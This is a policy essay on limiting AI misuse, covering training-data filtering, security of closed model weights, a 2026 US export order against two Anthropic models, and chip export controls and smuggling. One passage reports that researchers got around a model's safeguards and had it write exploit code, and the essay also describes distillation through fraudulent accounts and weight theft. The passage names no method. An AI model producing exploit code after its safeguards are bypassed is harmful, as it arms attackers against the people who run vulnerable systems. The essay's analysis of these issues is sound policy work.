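Moonshot tried something similar with a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

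One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted a model that programs well. Making a biological weapon depends more on specialised knowledge, which developers can leave out of the training data without making the model much worse at other tasks. Filtering may therefore work better for biology than for computer security. In computer security, making a model worse at attacking probably also makes it worse at finding flaws for defenders to fix, a drawback the industry letter would emphasise.

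*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how effective any of these safeguards will be. The safeguards also protect the public only from models whose developers use them. If one company filters its data and a competitor publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, attackers will use the competitor's. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because they threaten China too. Moonshot removed cyberattack material, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer will give up some capability to limit misuse, although the 9.5-point reduction was modest.

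## Closed model weights: secrecy, theft and restricted access

Keeping model weights secret is much easier than recalling them after publication. Recalling Kimi K3 would require finding and deleting every private copy, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only have to protect their own files. As with films, the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people hold a copy, and very few people hold closed weights. Even so, a well-guarded secret may not last long. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years.

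### How secrecy ends

Theft and insider leaks release the weights themselves. Distillation and independent rediscovery leave the weights secret but give other people a model with similar abilities.

| How secrecy ends | What outsiders get | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | The weights | Soviet spies obtaining the plutonium bomb's design |
| Leak by an insider | The weights | Khan taking centrifuge designs from his Dutch employer |
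| Distillation | A new model trained on the old one's answers | Volunteers building a substitute for the Battle.net game server |
| Independent rediscovery | A different model that can do much the same | Morland working out the hydrogen bomb from public sources |

Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen bomb design. After stealing the design, the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium, whereas a thief with the weights needs only enough servers to run them.

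The best-known leaks involved copies that developers had given to other people. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models. Hosted access avoids this risk because customers never receive the weights.

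A rival can distill a closed model without breaking in, by opening accounts and collecting its answers to an enormous number of questions. Copying the weights this way is much harder. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, but not the other layers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it was responding with software that detects suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on new accounts and information-sharing with other companies. These measures can make distillation (training a model on another model's answers) slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it completely, because rivals want to copy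 the same answers that customers pay for. Anthropic's figures don't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models, which might have been nearly as good without them.

### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines the five levels usually used to measure weight security, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

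| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, in their top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. They recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. They also recommend confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. These steps reduce the number of holders and the chance that the weights leak from any one of them.

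The size of the weights also helps protect them. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, a 500-gigabyte file would take 46 days to leave the building, which gives the developer time to notice a theft.

There is little public evidence about which level developers have reached, and outsiders can rarely check. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its most capable model, including limits on outgoing data. It said the measures should protect the weights against most criminal groups, but did not claim the same for sophisticated insiders or for governments that specifically target the company. By its own account, then, Anthropic had not fully reached level 3.

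### The rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration added a legal barrier alongside the technical ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights. Its new export classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

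The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. This was a sensible way to account for foreign availability, since there is little point in restricting what anyone can download. But operations are only a rough guide to ability. A developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the rule could have exempted a closed model much better than any published one.

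The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Commerce Department removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since no company had to obey the rule, nobody knows how well it would have worked.

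### Eighteen days in June

The government first tried to restrict a closed model in practice in June 2026. The 2025 rule, which covered the movement of weights, was still on the books, but the government used different powers. The Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using two models whose weights Anthropic was keeping private.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to defend their computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

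Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

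Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, companies could hardly release new ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

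Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreign hackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials still had reason to be cautious. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people, and one narrow bypass might have led to a broader one.

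On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

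The order took effect within hours, far faster than any court or regulator acted against file-sharing or gun files. It worked that quickly because every user had to go through Anthropic, an American company with a great deal to lose by disobeying. But the government could not limit the order's effect to the people it wanted to stop. Identity checks would have let Americans keep their access, though a determined foreigner could still have paid an American to use their account.

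### Whether using a model is exporting it

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

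The department often sends such "is-informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner. The licence terms were the same regardless of a person's nationality or the risk they posed.

The main legal dispute is over whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export when the model stays on an American server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or controlled technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill letting the department regulate remote access.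 Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency may already have. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that the bill would "clarify" the department's authority over cloud services. The government could also argue that a model that writes a working exploit for a foreign customer provides something much closer to controlled technology than ordinary cloud software does. The advisory opinions dealt with older products that could not do this.

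Legion LegalTech, an American customer whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. It argued that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The lawsuits over encryption controls and the *Progressive* case also ended without a final ruling, after the government backed down.

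The power may influence companies even if a court would have rejected it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models. He was referring to developers that ignore the voluntary process for showing the government new models before release, which an executive order set up on 2 June. Another developer had already agreed on 26 June to begin its release with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government.

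### Trust abroad

Foreign customers learned from the episode that they could lose an American model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that this risk drives them towards Chinese open-weight models, which no one can switch off. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and run. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

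Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these announcements as responses to the order. That may be true of the advertising, but no company could have built a model like GLM-5.2 in a day. They also note that Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and price probably explains much of it. The order gave foreign governments and companies a good reason to keep an alternative ready, but nobody has shown how many switched because of it.

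### Whether secrecy is worth the trouble

The security engineer Alec Muffett thinks developers are wasting their time trying to secure model weights. His essay *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* mainly compares them to Unix, an operating system that belonged to AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T gave it to them under strict conditions, which they largely ignored. Programmers copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years. By around 1995, Linux, a free, open-source system, had become a credible replacement, and most versions of Unix eventually died out.

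Unix is a weaker comparison for leaks than for replacement. Its code leaked because AT&T had given it to many universities, whereas the developers of closed models try not to give their weights to any customer. But Linux would have replaced Unix even if the code had never leaked, and open-weight models could replace closed ones in the same way. Linux took about two decades, but the companies that make open-weight models have far more money than the early Linux volunteers had, and their models are only months behind the closed ones.

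The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In 2026 the British government estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Both figures are approximate. Developers can tune a model to score well on popular tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Closed developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, so the lag behind those models is longer.

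Better security for closed weights can achieve less when open-weight models catch up quickly. Suppose an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months, and there is a 20% chance each year that someone will steal the closed model's weights and publish them. The chance of that happening within the six months is about 11%, so perfect security would keep the public from getting a model this good early in about one case in nine.

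That supports Muffett's conclusion for ordinary products, but a foreign intelligence service would not publish what it stole. It could use the model immediately, without the safeguards or monitoring that come with hosted access, and study it to improve its country's next model. Muffett is also mainly concerned with how companies stay ahead of competitors. Openness may well be the better way to win customers, but it doesn't help a developer trying to keep a dangerous ability from attackers until defences are ready.

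The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Members of Project Glasswing can use the time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally capable model. A few months would help much less against a pandemic virus, because vaccines take so long to produce.

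## AI chips and computing power: can a physical bottleneck be held?

Nobody can train or run a leading model without chips, so *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compared them with the fissile material in nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for the factories that make AI chips, but much less well for chips already on sale.

### Who can make them

Nvidia designs most AI chips, but AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design them. Nvidia's software is harder to replace than its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

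Manufacturing has far fewer suppliers. A factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and the Dutch government has never let ASML send one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that had not yet produced working chips. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with ASML's older machines by printing each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

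TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

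No country can yet make a leading AI chip by itself, whereas Kemp thought nearly any country could build a basic uranium centrifuge. Chip production may therefore be easier to control than enrichment, as long as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate with the United States, as CoCom's members did.

### How chips differ from uranium

Hardly any business has a use for weapons-grade uranium, but companies buy millions of AI chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 had as much computing power as about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors can treat 25 missing kilograms of uranium-235 as an emergency, but with chip sales this large, nobody could respond that way to every missing box.

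Export controls on AI chips may not need to stop all smuggling. A few hundred smuggled chips won't let a Chinese company overtake OpenAI, so a policy meant to keep Chinese developers behind can work despite substantial smuggling. But if the aim is to stop a terrorist group from running a dangerous open-weight model, even one smuggled server with eight chips is too many.

A chip's owner can also rent it to someone in another country, which is impossible with the uranium in a bomb. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country that can't buy new chips falls behind even if it keeps all its old ones. But a rule that names particular chips or speeds soon covers ordinary products, which was also a problem for CoCom.

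### Rules and reversals

American rules have generally become stricter since 2022, with several reversals on sales to China.

| Date | Change in American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send China chips above certain performance thresholds, and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Thresholds tightened to cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added |
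| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| May 2025 | Government says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again |
| January 2026 | Sales of the faster H200 allowed case by case, with a volume cap and a 25% charge |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips used in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |

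The H20 alone added a great deal to China's supply. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). After Washington allowed sales again, China restricted imports of the chip.

The government was prepared to license H200 sales that could have given China more computing power than smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the cap would have allowed sales of about 900,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100. Actual sales seem to have been much lower. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still earned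 $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The United States also has a weaker case for asking allies to give up sales when it licenses its own companies to sell.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

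The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing. Epoch AI reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

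That agreement is weak evidence, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. No court has yet established that Megaspeed's chips went to China. The Hao Global case, which produced a plea deal, involved only 1,776 chips.

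CNAS had made a similar estimate, that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, and CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces, though it considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable.

Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

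Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to deny the smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it happens, but he did not indicate its scale.

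Officials have also been slow to act on what they knew. They began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until November 2026. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

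### Rented chips

None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

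Even perfect customs enforcement would have left Chinese developers a legal and convenient alternative, which was to rent computing power. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 9 million were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. That is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. It is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented, and most of that capacity was surely serving other customers.

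### What the controls achieved

China has about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, while the United States has 72%, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The controls don't explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But a chip shortage limits how many paying customers a company can serve, so the controls may also have reduced that revenue.

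Chinese developers have said that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers who are behind have a reason to blame chips, but these two had little to gain from telling Washington that its export controls were working.

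Critics think the controls mainly pushed China to manage without the restricted technology. Chatham House points out that DeepSeek built a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. It also mentions the advanced phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite the restrictions. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* similarly found that the Chinese firms affected by the American rule of 2007 spent much more on research afterwards.

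DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it seems. The company trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its engineers did remarkable work with few chips, but those chips were American-designed, so the model doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done with Huawei's.

Much of the dispute is about whether to sell China chips, chipmaking equipment or neither. Nvidia and its supporters argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing weakened this argument by restricting H20 imports as soon as Washington allowed them. China evidently wants its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, which makes equipment controls more important because they limit how many it can make. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs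 a New Theory* is generally critical of export controls but accepts that equipment controls still impose real costs and delays.

Both sides may be right, because the controls probably made China more determined to replace American chips and also made it harder to do so. Judging by Huawei's small output, the added difficulty has had the larger effect so far, but that would change if China built its own machine for printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

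### Tracking chips

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Companies would report every sale or move, and auditors would check the records against the serial numbers of the chips on site. A registry should reveal gaps like the one in Megaspeed's inventory early enough to investigate them.

Counting chips in person is expensive, so some proposals would check their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only its secret key can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics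 allows. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

The method depends on keeping each chip's key secret. Someone who extracted the key could answer location checks from a computer in Malaysia while the chip worked in China, and a single flaw that exposed every chip's key would make this possible for all of them. Slow networks would also make some honest owners fail the test. A chip that stops answering may be smuggled, broken or unplugged, so someone would still have to visit to find out which.

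The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits, location checks and certification by American companies that keep control of their chips as acceptable methods. A more cautious amendment from Huizenga (2026) would first have the government assess which methods are reliable.

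The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the bill's location checks would give hackers another way to attack systems that use the chips. Nvidia has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a kill switch. That addresses the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but not the objection about hackers, because any added code can contain mistakes.

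Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking its chips. According to Faisal, it said on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

### Checking customers and data centres

Location checks don't address rental, because a rented chip stays where it is allowed to be. Cloud companies would have to check their customers instead, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the government can't know how China is using American computing power or getting around the rules.

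The November 2026 rule is a step in that direction. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

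A Chinese developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, so the sites would have to stay unconnected, and training one large model across them would be very slow. Running a finished model for customers is much easier to split, since each site can handle different requests. The rule is therefore better suited to limiting training than use. A shell company in a third country might avoid both limits if the cloud company doesn't discover who owns it.

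Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and check who is using them. Very large sites are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, but smuggled chips can go to many small ones. A visit also shows only that the chips were there that day. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes 2,400 chips from a $120 million order, which was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. American inspectors would need China's consent to look for missing chips there, and no agreement gives them the kind of access that nuclear inspectors have.

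### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to putting several of these measures into law. On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott endorsed adding three bills to the annual defence bill, and Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The defence bill had not yet passed.

Besides the Chip Security Act, the package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission. The Dutch government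 has a lot to lose by adopting matching rules, because ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

A separate bill would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. It passed the Senate in May, according to New Kerala (2026), but still needed House approval. It might curb smuggling as much as a technical fix would, since large schemes involve many employees and Epoch AI assumes that most smuggling goes unnoticed.

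Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Some American conservatives also object. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants Congress to leave chip rules out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing power becomes less useful as people learn to get the same results with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $169 would cost $1 two years later.

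That figure measures the price of running models, not the computing power needed to train them. Prices fall partly because chips improve and companies compete for customers. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about 3.2-fold on another. The paper attributes a roughly threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms.

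A country that can't buy new chips benefits mainly from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 1,000 old chips could do the work of 9,000 after two years, which is a large gain but far less than 169-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is an eightfold reduction in two years. If a rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer could escape it two years later by training a model as capable as one at that threshold with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would make the two-year reduction between about 3-fold and 28-fold. The data end in 2023, before developers began spending so much computing power on later stages of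 training.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a chip advantage lasts. If a country has a tenth as much computing power as the leader and gets no new chips, a 2.8-fold yearly improvement would let it match the leader's current model in about 2.2 years. If its computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs only about 1.2 years. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, seem to trail by less than that, perhaps because their developers rent chips abroad and learn from American models' answers. A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how many chips one developer can devote to a single model.

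Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as the leader keeps advancing, but they can only delay when the rival reaches any particular ability. Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would eventually cover home computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.
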